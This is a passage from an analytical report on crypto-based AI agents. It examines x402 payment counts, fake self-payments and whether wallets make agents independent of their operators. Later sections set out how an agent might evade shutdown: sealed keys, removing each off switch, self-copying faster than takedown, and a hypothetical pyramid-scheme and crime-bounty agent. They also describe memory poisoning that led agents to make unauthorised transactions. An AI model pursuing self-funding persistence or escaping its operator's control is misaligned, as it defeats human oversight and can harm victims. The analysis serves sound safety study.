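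The 445 active wallets sent 87,359 transactions, an average of about 196 each. Most of them probably did more than register, although a few busy ones could account for much of the activity. Trades on decentralised exchanges made up 15% of the transactions, and transfers of tokens or of a network's own currency another 23%. The researchers could not classify 52%. An ordinary crypto user could produce a similar mix of transactions.

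Transaction timing would help separate people from software, as it does for DX Terminal Pro, but it can't distinguish a language model from a fixed script.

### Code repositories, stars and downloads

GitHub stars show that developers noticed a project. Downloads reflect use more closely, but a server that reinstalls a package for every code test can add hundreds of downloads without a new user. Neither figure shows whether anybody gave the software a funded wallet.

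Recent code changes are better evidence that a project is active. Shen and colleagues found 364 projects with both a token and a public repository, and compared the two at the start of September 2026.

| | Code changed in the last 180 days | No recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Token worth more than $1 million | 120 | 50 |
| Token worth less | 107 | 87 |

Only a third of the projects had both an active repository and a token worth more than $1 million. The researchers found another 441 projects with code but no token, and the code of 266 of them had changed recently. Counting tokens misses all 441, and counting repositories misses any project that keeps its code private.

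Repositories can also contain hints about custody. Only two of 560 agent repositories mentioned either of two Ethereum standards that let an owner give software limited powers over an account. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents overwhelmingly use bare private keys or their operators' wallets. That may be too strong, because a wallet company such as Coinbase or Circle can enforce limits on its own servers without either standard appearing in the developer's code.

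### What would make these figures evidence of autonomy?

Each figure would need different additional information before it could show execution autonomy.

| Figure | What it does show | What would have to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Agents launched | Interest among creators, and how easy launching is | How many still run, can sign, and have paid without approval |
| Token value and holders | Speculation and public attention | Treasury trades, with proof of what started each one |
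| Registered identities | Interest in the standard, and sometimes a hope of free tokens | A working service, a separate agent wallet and a record of approvals |
| Feedback | Use of the reputation registry, some of it probably coordinated | Proof that the reviewer paid for a task, and that the agent acted without approval |
| Active linked wallets | That someone or something used the key | The key's permissions, and logs linking the model's decisions to transactions |
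| Stars, downloads and code changes | Developer interest and activity | The number of deployments with a funded wallet, and their approval settings |

Some of this would be fairly easy to collect. Developers who use GAME need an access key from Virtuals, so the company can probably tell which of those agents still call a model. For the identity registry, Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent's file exists and follows the required format, and would hide agents that fail it from search tools. That would remove many of the empty entries. An agent whose operator approves every payment by hand could still pass, because the registration file describes the agent's services but not who confirms its transactions.

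## How many agent payments come from independent agents?

The number of payments seems to be better evidence of working agents than the number of registrations, because a payment moves money and registering an agent costs almost nothing, but it also includes payments that go back to the sender. People usually quote the number of payments made over x402, Coinbase's protocol for paying for web requests with stablecoins. Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, had counted over 100 million of them on the Base network by mid-2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that about 85% of the x402 payments on Base went back to the wallet that sent them or to another wallet that could be linked to it.

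### From a web request to a settlement

Web servers report the outcome of each request with a number, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. The number 402 means "Payment Required", and it had little use until x402 adopted it. Suppose a trading agent wants a market report that a data service sells for one cent:

1. The agent's program asks the service's server for the report.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and states the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
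3. The program signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC from its wallet to that address, then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes x402 payments, checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the gas.
5. The USDC contract moves the cent, which completes one settlement, and the server sends the report.

Galaxy, a crypto finance company, points out that the facilitator never holds the payer's money or private key. The payer's signature determines who gets paid and how much. Because the facilitator pays the gas, an agent can spend USDC without owning any ether, and very small payments become practical. At a standard US card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, cited by Jin and colleagues, collecting one cent would cost the seller about 30 cents.

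Settlements don't match purchases exactly, even when everyone is honest. In one of the GitHub problem reports that Jin and colleagues collected, a project did the paid work after checking an authorisation but never completed the settlement. In another, a server rejected a payment that the buyer had authorised.

### Why the ledger can't identify the payer

When a buyer pays for a one-cent report through x402, the request, the reply and the delivery all happen on ordinary web servers. The ledger records only the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount and the facilitator that submitted the payment. The purchase therefore leaves the same kind of record whether the buyer is a language model that has decided it needs the report, a script that buys it every hour, a person typing a command, or the seller using a second wallet. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for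 the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, notes that nothing in x402 requires an agent.

A high payment rate can at least rule out that a person approved each payment. x402 has no approval step, though a wallet can ask its owner before signing. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, about three a second, day and night. Nobody could have confirmed those one by one, so the wallet had execution autonomy. Bitquery adds that the ledger doesn't record whether an AI was behind the payments. The wallet paid 183,820 different amounts, which would fit a service that charges by usage, but a script that picks amounts at random could also produce that variety.

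The ledger doesn't label x402 payments either. On Base, they use a signing method that predates x402 and that shops, trading venues and bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains) also use. Ling and colleagues therefore counted a transfer only if it used that method and a known facilitator had submitted it. Their total depends heavily on this rule, as the table shows for the same 280 days.

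| What counts as a payment | Total value |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer by an address that ever submitted a signed authorisation | $42.3 billion |
| Every signed authorisation | $772.1 million |
| Signed authorisations submitted by a known facilitator (the study's rule) | $44.1 million |
| Of those, payments to a service in Coinbase's x402 catalogue | $13.3 million |

The labels in some data sets are more certain than the ledger data justifies. Dune, a blockchain data platform, classifies agentic payments as business-to-business commerce with "confidence = high".

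### Three classes of payment

Ling and colleagues counted 136,708,672 settlements on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, worth $44,121,384 in total, or about 32 cents each on average. The settlements came from 491,587 wallets and went to 116,781 recipients through 30 facilitators. Coinbase alone handled 63.5% of them. Ling and colleagues also counted 49.5 million settlements worth $9.0 million on Solana, but treat that figure as an upper limit because Solana's ledger has no marker equivalent to the one on Base.

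The main test for fake payments was whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. Investigators usually look for machine-like timing, identical amounts and many wallets with one source of funds, but legitimate agents can show all three. A program that buys data at a tenth of a cent per call will pay identical amounts around the clock, and a wallet company may fund all its customers' agents from one account.

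To form the groups, the researchers traced each wallet's funding source. They linked wallets with the same funder only if that funder dealt almost entirely with one operation, so that customers of the same exchange would not be grouped together. They also linked batches of wallets whose addresses shared a pattern of characters unlikely to occur by chance. They then sorted every settlement into one of three classes.

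| Class | What the ledger shows | Share of settlements | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer and recipient are one wallet, or all the money stays inside a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | The payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's group, or the payer belongs to no known group | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

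Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Most of the other fictitious payments came from four closed groups. The hubs, the addresses that collected each group's payments, received $779,489 in total and sent all of it back into their groups. If even one cent left a group, the researchers classed its payments as internal rather than fictitious, so the 21.20% fictitious share is a cautious minimum.

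The internal class depends more on the grouping. One group, which includes a service called t54, made 29.5 million settlements, and 0.9% of them went outside the group. About 70% of its paying wallets made their first payment on the same day. Another group, ainalyst, made 8.9 million settlements, and 1,139 of them went to outsiders.

Shared funding alone could be misleading, so the researchers recalculated the totals without the groups linked only by it. The combined share of fictitious and internal settlements fell from 84.98% to 72.38%. Excluding only the largest group, lnpay, gives 61.90%. Even if the researchers were wrong about lnpay, most settlements on Base were therefore not payments between demonstrably separate parties.

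### How lnpay's money went round

The lnpay group produced 23% of all the settlements in the study with very little money. Its funder put in 10,000 USDC and gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. Those wallets made 31,551,433 payments to lnpay's hub and none to an outside seller. The hub took in $415,765, about 1.3 cents per payment, and sent $408,848 (98.34%) back to the funder, so the payments used up only $6,917.

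If an operator starts with capital K, pays p per settlement and sends the money round m times, the number of settlements is

N = m × K / p.

Spending $10,000 once, at an average of 1.32 cents per payment, would produce about 760,000 settlements, so 42 rounds would produce lnpay's total. The actual flows were more complicated, because giving even 40 USDC to each of 337 wallets takes $13,480. The funder must therefore have reused money that had come back or added more. The wallets also paid one another. Of the $1,261,430 they received over x402, only $314 came from outside the group.

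The operator spent a net of about one dollar for every 4,560 settlements. Someone looking only at the count would have seen 31.6 million machine payments in a few months, all correctly signed and recorded.

### Why a payment count is cheap to manufacture

An operator who pays itself gets the principal back, and a facilitator pays the gas. Ling and colleagues estimated the gas cost from a sample of receipts. A settlement used 86,288 units of gas on average, at 0.0098 gwei each, or about 846 gwei. For 136.7 million settlements, that is roughly 116 ether, which they value at $355,583 using ether's price over the period. Anyone could therefore have reproduced the whole count at a cost to the facilitators of about that much.

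The gas estimate is rough because its sample had only 39 receipts, all from one day in June. A larger sample of 612 receipts, spread across months and facilitators, gave an estimate of $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent per settlement. Bitquery's figures for August 2026 are close to that. Gas cost about a fifth of the typical 0.6-cent payment on Base.

Operators also have reasons to inflate the count. x402scan, a public index, ranks services by completed transactions, and promoters of several tokens cite payment volume. Goodhart's law predicts that people will distort a statistic once they can gain by raising it.

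The monthly figures fit this explanation better than they fit a growing market.

| Month | Wallets that paid | Settlements per paying wallet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 |

The number of paying wallets fell by 92%, while each remaining wallet paid far more often. New customers would normally increase the number of wallets. On 1 January 2026 Coinbase began charging a fee per settlement, and daily settlements fell by about 684,000. Some of the large groups also shut down that month, so the fee may not be the only cause. The release of x402's second version in December had no visible effect. From January to June, the network averaged about 145,500 settlements a day.

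### How much of the money could be independent trade?

Ling and colleagues give a range for independent trade. The upper bound, which includes everything they could not prove fictitious, is $20,258,746, or 45.92% of the total value. Excluding the internal payments lowers it to $12,835,402.

The lower bound is $187,861, or 0.43% of the value. It covers unattributed payments to services in the catalogue Coinbase runs to help agents find x402 sellers. The upper bound is 108 times larger.

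The true amount of independent trade could be below the $187,861 lower bound. The payers behind that figure have no known link to the services, but an operator could hide one by funding each wallet separately. The $187,861 is still the best-documented amount.

The catalogue overstates the number of sellers. Its 25,163 listings for Base led to 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had received at least $10. Two sellers produced 77% of the listings from templates and together earned about $2,234. When the researchers sent one request to each of the 910 servers behind the listings, only 474 replied with a demand for payment.

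Ling and colleagues also tried to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled 500 payers as organic, not organic or ambiguous from their records, and the researchers trained three statistical models on the labels. By majority vote, the models flagged 87.82% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows the correct labels. Genuine agents repeat themselves much as fake ones do, so the labellers and the models could make the same mistake. The researchers rightly leave this result out of their bounds.

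The researchers also scored how strongly each wallet's payments followed a daily cycle, with zero meaning a constant rate around the clock. Wallets that paid advertised services had a median score of 0.79, compared with 0.12 for the linked groups and 0.08 for the fictitious payers. The payers most likely to be real customers were therefore active during roughly human hours. They may be people, or agents that work when their users do.

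### Could the internal payments have real customers behind them?

A wallet company's internal payments could reflect real use. lnpay describes itself on its website as a payment gateway, and Ling and colleagues cite it as an example of how companies that hold wallets for customers' agents work. Suppose such a gateway's customers pay a monthly bill by card, and each time a customer's agent requests data, the gateway moves one cent from a wallet it controls to its own hub. The 31.6 million payments could then match 31.6 million real requests, even though the money kept returning to the company.

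The ledger can't rule this out, and the researchers do not claim that lnpay lacks customers or meant to mislead anyone. They answer that nobody counts a card processor's internal bookkeeping as sales by independent merchants. That is a good reason not to count 337 wallets as 337 independent agents, but it doesn't settle whether agents used the service, since one wallet might serve thousands of customers.

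The timing evidence is inconclusive. lnpay's daily-cycle score was 0.010, meaning its activity was spread almost evenly over the day, as expected from a script. A gateway with customers in many time zones could produce the same pattern if it shared each wallet among them. Customer records or server logs would be better evidence, but the ledger contains neither.

The other objection is that the lower bound may be too low, perhaps by a wide margin. About $12.6 million of the unattributed payments went to recipients outside Coinbase's catalogue. Some of these recipients may be private services, such as a company that sells data to a few partners and has no reason to advertise, or sellers that list themselves elsewhere.

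The unattributed class probably also contains operators who paid themselves without being caught. The three wallets that paid themselves in November were first funded by two large exchanges, Binance and Gate, which the researchers deliberately did not treat as links. Their 27.1 million payments counted as fictitious only because payer and recipient were the same address. If the owner had sent the money to a second wallet, also funded through an exchange, those payments could have ended up in the unattributed class.

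### Why other counts differ

Jin and colleagues counted 11,641,544 settlements on Base, worth $639,049, in the 30 days before 3 August 2026. That was 388,051 a day, 2.7 times the average for January to June. They used a similar rule, with a list of 21 facilitators, but did not test who controlled the wallets. The average payment was 5.5 cents. The longer study's average was higher, at 32 cents, partly because its November self-payments averaged more than 80 cents.

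Much of the increase may come from the single busy wallet that Bitquery found. The wallet started in mid-July, so at a constant rate it would have made about 4.8 million payments before Jin and colleagues collected their data. That would be around 40% of the payments they counted, if their list included the wallet's facilitators.

Jin and colleagues describe a broad market of 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, but few of those sellers appear to have run a lasting business, based on Bitquery's data. Of the 80,642 addresses on Base that received a payment in July, 79,301 received fewer than ten, and only 4.6% of that group received anything in August. Roughly three quarters of the 1,341 addresses with at least ten payments in July were still trading a month later. The median seller in August took in $2.50.

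Bitquery's headline figure of $2.59 billion for August has a much wider scope because it covers every signed authorisation on five networks. One bridge contract accounts for 88% of the money. On Polygon, Bitquery also found 5.7 million one-cent payments circulating between a few hundred wallets and a few dozen recipients.

The *Geography of Crypto Report 2026* from Chainalysis counts more than 138 million x402 payments on Base since May 2025. According to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, the figure covers the 16 months to September 2026 and doesn't measure users or dollars. It is close to the 136.7 million in Ling and colleagues' study, but the periods differ. Adding the 11.6 million payments that Jin and colleagues counted in July to that study's total gives over 148 million by early August, so Chainalysis must have used a narrower rule or a different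 set of facilitators. The press accounts don't explain which.

Chainalysis also sees signs that people are using x402 for real work. According to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The share of new wallets that received more money within 30 days rose from 70.6% to 89.3%. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* applies this share to active wallets in general, but Chainalysis included only wallets that had paid on at least two different days.

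Neither trend distinguishes customers from operators who pay themselves. An operator who gives hundreds of wallets 40 USDC each also uses them quickly and refills them. In Ling and colleagues' data, fictitious and internal payers were more likely to be active repeatedly than payers overall. Only about 2% of them were active on just one day, compared with 73% of payers across the network.

The table sets out the scope of each count.

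| Source | Networks and period | Payments | Value | Test for linked wallets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Traced funding and returned money |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 | None |
| Chainalysis, in press reports | Base, May 2025 to September 2026 | Over 138 million | Not given | None reported |
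| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Removed self-payments and some concentrated flows |
| Bitquery | Five networks, August 2026, all signed authorisations | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | Looked at the largest flows |

Not all of the remaining differences can be explained. Hodge's total is slightly below the $53.2 million that Ling and colleagues found on Base and Solana alone, even though it covers a longer period and a third network. Visa gives an "adjusted" value of about $15.0 million for 109.6 million transactions since May 2025. Cryptopolitan (2026) reports 8.7 million x402 transfers in the week of 17 August, almost all on Base, but Bitquery found 9.7 million on Base in the whole month. Growth rates calculated from two different sources will mean very little until the firms publish their facilitator lists and rules.

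### How many of the payers are AI agents?

An independent payer may still be a person or a fixed script. Of these analysts, only Hodge estimates how much of the money came from AI agents. Hodge first removes wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which leaves $25.62 million of the original $52.7 million. These filters don't trace funding, so a hub like lnpay's, with 337 paying wallets, could pass them.

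Two tests for agents are then applied to the remaining payers. To pass the looser test, a wallet must pay through a facilitator, average less than a dollar per payment and vary its amounts. To pass the stricter test, it must also keep up this pattern for months and either have an ERC-8004 identity, which anyone can register, or have paid more than one seller. The looser test attributes about $1.9 million to agents, or 7.5% of the screened money, and the stricter test attributes about $154,000, or 0.6%. Hodge puts agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

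These percentages are the share of the screened money that came from wallets matching Hodge's idea of an agent, which explores several services at varying prices. Hodge acknowledges that many real agents may do a single job and pay one service repeatedly. A language model that buys the same one-cent report every morning, for example, would fail both tests. A script that buys from several usage-priced services for months would pass the stricter one.

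## Does a wallet free an agent from the people who run it?

An agent that earned enough money could pay for its own server and language model use, and might then keep running after its operator lost interest. Coinbase advertises its Agentic Wallets for both earning money and paying for computing, but doesn't claim that an agent could keep running without its operator. Allen and colleagues report that projects building wallets and payment protocols for agents often go further and claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own.

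Marino and Juels agree that crypto gives agents new powers, but warn that it also makes harmful agents harder to stop. Allen and colleagues reject the builders' claim, because an operator can still switch off an agent that has a wallet. Ari Juels also co-edited the paper by Allen and colleagues and is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company, so neither paper comes from outside the industry.

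### How crypto could make an agent harder to restrain

Marino and Juels argue that four properties of cryptocurrencies and smart contracts create kinds of harm that don't arise when an agent has access only to ordinary money.

| Property | What it means | Harm that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No bank or government can freeze an account or halt a transfer | "Autonomy": a harmful agent can keep trading, defrauding people or buying computing power |
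| Immutability | Nobody can reverse a payment or, in most cases, change a smart contract | Also "autonomy": mistakes and thefts are permanent, and a harmful contract stays open |
| Pseudonymity | An address doesn't reveal who owns it | "Anonymity": investigators can't trace the harm to a particular agent, or may not notice it |
| Trustless transactions | A smart contract pays as soon as its conditions are met | "Automaticity": strangers will supply or work for an agent without having to trust it |

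By "autonomy" they mean that outsiders can't stop the agent, which is a different matter from who approves its payments.

Their main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. No bank holds the proceeds, so none can freeze them, and the victims can't reverse their payments. Because nobody can connect the contract to the agent, the authorities don't know which program to shut down or how many others are doing the same. The agent then puts some of the money into a second contract that offers a bounty for a crime. That contract automatically pays whoever commits the crime, perhaps long after the agent is shut down.

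Marino and Juels also want safety researchers to treat access to crypto as a "dangerous capability", the field's term for an ability that could let a model cause great harm. A program that copies itself needs computing power, which money can buy. Some evaluations of self-copying already test whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

The researchers acknowledge that the argument is weaker where the four properties have gaps. Exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money can demand identification, stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, some smart contracts include an emergency exit, and Ethereum has rolled back transactions at least once. The pyramid scheme is also hypothetical. In the real incidents the researchers cite, such as the AIXBT theft and Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift, the operators lost money but could still stop their agents.

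Marino and Juels's example is most convincing about the contract, since the pyramid scheme would go on taking deposits even if the operator deleted the agent the next morning. People have published such contracts too. Marino and Juels answer that agents work at a greater scale and make their own mistakes. That is a reasonable ground for concern, but it doesn't show that a wallet makes the agent itself hard to switch off.

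### Automation without independence

Allen and colleagues trace much of the confusion to two meanings of "autonomous". In AI, the word describes a system that acts on what it perceives and has learned, rather than following fixed rules. In blockchain writing, it describes a program, such as a smart contract, that resists tampering, censorship and shutdown. They call the second meaning "execution autonomy". The name is unfortunate because this kind of autonomy has nothing to do with whether a person approves each payment.

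A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy, because it doesn't make the model more intelligent or the server harder to unplug. It lets the agent trade and pay without human approval, which Allen and colleagues class as automation. They add that automation doesn't need a blockchain, since programs can also use centralised financial services. Coinbase for Agents, for example, connects an assistant to an ordinary exchange account.

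A wallet does make one real difference, because a blockchain can process an agent's payments on the same terms as a person's, and nobody can easily censor them. In conventional finance, according to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026), software must get through account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, and decisions about who is liable for it. DeFi services require none of this.

Stablecoin issuers and some wallet companies can still block a payment, so an agent's payments are fully uncensorable only if it controls its own key and uses a currency with no issuer, such as ether. x402, however, was built around stablecoins. Even uncensorable payments only limit what banks and regulators can do, and the operator can still stop the program that makes them.

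### Four things an agent would need

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a bolder argument in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that sustains its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human involvement. They accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but think one is possible in the near term because developers already have most of the parts.

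To persist without its operator, an agent would need at least the four things in the table.

| Requirement | Has a deployed system had it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sole control of a key | Apparently, with conditions attached | Published descriptions of tee_hee_he and Spore.fun |
| Income that covers its costs | Some agents have had income, but none has been shown to cover its costs unaided | Token launches; a developer's report of one profitable-looking week |
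| Computing power | It is on sale for crypto | Cloud services that accept crypto; a self-renting server network tested in a simulation |
| Access to a model | It is on sale for crypto | Services that sell model use, at least one of them without accounts |

The last two rows show that an agent could buy what it needs, but not that any agent has kept doing so without human help.

### Keys that the operator cannot copy

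Wallet companies use TEEs to keep keys away from agents. Some developers instead have the agent's program generate its key inside a TEE, so that they can't get the key themselves. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents whose owners have died, calls such an agent "sovereign" because nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract its keys or sign in its place.

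One early attempt was an agent called tee_hee_he. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), its account and wallet credentials were kept inside a TEE, with a timed release that let people recover them later. A timed release is sensible because the money would be lost if the only machine holding the key failed, but it also meant that the agent's sole control was temporary.

Spore.fun is a more ambitious project that Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, which supplies TEE computing, built with the Eliza framework. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) compares it to a "hunger games for AI agents". Each agent has a token and can produce two child agents when the token's fully diluted value (its price multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist) reaches 500,000, presumably in dollars. If the value falls too low, the agent "dies" and its remaining money goes back to its parent.

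*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun to support its claim that agents already hold their own wallets and pay for their own model use, with "no human able to reach in and stop them". The paper is also speculative, and this claim is too strong. People wrote the rules for reproduction and death, token holders vote on the child agents, and traders' buying and selling determines whether an agent reaches either threshold. A token with a supply of one billion would reach a market value of 500,000 dollars at a price of a twentieth of a cent, even if very little of it had been traded. Spore.fun therefore selects agents for the attention they attract, and its agents depend on a crowd instead of a single operator.

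Owners may also keep more control than the word "sovereign" suggests. In the ordinary case that *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes, the person behind the agent holds the "owner keys", sets its objective and takes the surplus. If an owner key can change the program or withdraw the money, sealing the signing key inside a TEE does much less to make the agent independent.

Even an agent with no owner key has a host, which can turn off the machine or interfere with the program. Allen and colleagues describe rollback attacks, in which the host interrupts a TEE and restores it to an earlier state. If an agent pays 30 dollars for a server and the host then restores a copy from an hour before the payment, the payment is still on the ledger, but the agent has no record of it and may pay again. Systems that keep a shared record across several machines can prevent this, though designs that rely on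 a blockchain for the record often have flaws.

Anyone who can alter what the agent reads may be able to misuse its wallet without the key. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to the stored memory of ElizaOS agents led them to make unauthorised transactions. A TEE would keep a dishonest host out of that memory, but it wouldn't detect a hidden instruction in a social media post the agent fetches.

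### An agent whose designers kept the off switches

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* is unusually frank about what its own blockchain agent depends on. The agent can keep running only while several conditions hold. Its funder controls one of them, its operator controls another, and a single key controls a third. The researchers then work out which upgrades would remove each form of control:

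- if the agent earned money and its own key controlled the spending, the funder could no longer starve it;
- if a TEE or multi-party computation protected the key, the operator could no longer use it;
- if a committee replaced the single key, no one person could block the agent;
- if the agent could calculate new keys from its own, it could create child agents with their own identities.

Each upgrade seems modest on its own and has an ordinary justification, such as better security. Together they would produce an agent that funds and copies itself, without the controls that now let one operator halt it, though it would still depend on its blockchain. The researchers therefore regard the agent's present dependencies as safety features, and say it should not be able to earn money or copy itself until people can vote to pause it.

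This is probably the best evidence on sole control, because it comes from people who want such an agent to work yet explain why theirs isn't independent.

### Earning more than it costs to run

Qu and colleagues give the condition for an agent to fund itself as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period. The costs are for model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts that the agent has to repeat.

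Two of the figures they cite show how close an agent's earnings and running costs might be. A developer reported that an agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, an AI company, reports that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, an agent running all week would cost $168, leaving about $32 for anything the hourly figure excludes. At $2 an hour, it would lose about $136.

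The comparison is only suggestive, because the figures come from different systems and both come from people with something to promote. One good week doesn't show that a business is viable, and a publishing platform can close an account. It also matters whose account it was, since an agent that earns through its developer's account still needs the developer.

Agents did much worse on harder work. In the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects such as 3D modelling and architectural design, the best agents completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. That result dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it's a poor guide to what an agent could earn now. But it does show why succeeding at separate steps isn't enough, because customers pay for finished jobs and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

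Qu and colleagues found that crypto agents with their own wallets usually depend on a single source of money, typically issuing a memecoin. A launch that raised 5,000 dollars would cover costs of 168 dollars a week for about 30 weeks. The agent would meet the break-even condition over that period, but only by spending what the coin's buyers had paid. It would need another launch, or paying customers, before the money ran out.

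Truth Terminal, which Qu and colleagues describe as managing a cryptocurrency wallet, doesn't help the case, because its developer ran the wallet for it.

### Renting servers and buying model use

Buying the remaining necessities is easier. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* points to Venice.ai, which sells access to open-weight models (models anyone may download) for cryptocurrency and requires no account. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, also accepts crypto. Phala and other cloud services rent out computing power on similar terms.

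These sellers can still refuse an agent's business, so an agent with one supplier has swapped its dependence on an operator for dependence on a company. Open-weight models help, because several companies can offer the same model and the agent can switch. It also needs a way to survive the loss of its server. Qu and colleagues argue that it could copy itself to new hosts, and that the family of copies will last if

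λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

that is, if it starts copies faster than others shut them down. Ten copies that add two a week and lose one would number 14 after four weeks. If hosts learned to recognise them and closed three a week, the last would disappear after ten weeks. Every copy also has bills to pay, so copying a loss-making agent only increases the losses.

The server network described in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) comes closest to this design. A person starts one node, and the software is then meant to rent more servers and reproduce, guided only by economic settings that each new node inherits. The researchers describe it as the first self-replicating economic agent that acquires physical infrastructure through a commercial market. They ran the real code on copies of the Bitcoin network and a server rental market, ahead of full-scale live deployment.

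Such a simulation can show that the code makes payments and reproduces correctly, but not whether real hosting companies would tolerate the network or real customers would pay for it. The nodes also seem to follow fixed economic rules without using a language model. If so, they avoid one of the four requirements and are evidence more about self-funding software than about AI.

### How rare are self-funding agents?

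Xia and colleagues map agent projects and research by level of autonomy, trust model, and whether an agent only uses blockchains or also helps to run them. The most crowded regions contain tools that check smart contracts for errors, DeFi trading agents with limited permissions, and services that prove which model produced an answer. One of the three emptiest is for fully autonomous agents that fund their own operations from income on the blockchain.

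The finding supports Qu and colleagues, who also report that fully self-sovereign agents are absent. But the map is an expert judgement based on 20 selected projects and a review of the research, and its dots are illustrative, so it doesn't give a percentage. Its empty region also covers only self-funding agents that help run a blockchain, for example by voting on its rules, and whose honesty is secured by a deposit they lose if caught cheating. An agent like Spore.fun's, which relies on a TEE instead, would appear elsewhere on the map.

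Xia and colleagues also give reason to doubt that many agents earn enough to cover their costs. They looked for economic rules that would make agents and token holders profit from useful behaviour, and listed "Speculation dominates" as the main gap.

### What deployed agents can and cannot prove

A deployed agent with money in its wallet doesn't prove that AI systems can already support themselves. Proof would require several months of accounts in which payments from unrelated customers cover every cost, including the model and the server. The customers must be unrelated because an operator can send an agent money from a second wallet, as many x402 payers seem to have done. The operator would also have to be unable to stop the agent or top up its balance. Some systems have had sealed keys and others have had income, but no published case appears to meet all of these conditions.

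The lack of a clear example doesn't prove that AI systems can't support themselves, because few developers have tried to build one that does. They have good reasons not to, since an owner who wants the profits has little use for an agent that keeps them. Gong argues that agents are valuable in finance to the extent that people can safely delegate to them, which requires mandates, records and somebody accountable. British financial firms seem to agree. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms used AI and 55% of reported uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share of uses were fully autonomous.

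Qu and colleagues think some developers will build independent agents anyway, either as an experiment or because an agent that can switch suppliers is less exposed to a suspended account. Such an agent would only need to be profitable at one narrow task. If one already existed and its owner kept quiet, a search of the ledger would not find it, because its payments would look like anybody else's.

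A developer could test this directly by giving an agent a sealed key and a fixed sum, publishing all its costs and income, and promising to add nothing more. If the agent went broke, that would show only that one agent, with one model and one line of work, had failed. If it succeeded, the developer would have released a program that could pay to keep itself running, which is why *Internalising the Identity Primitive* calls for the pause mechanism to be built first.
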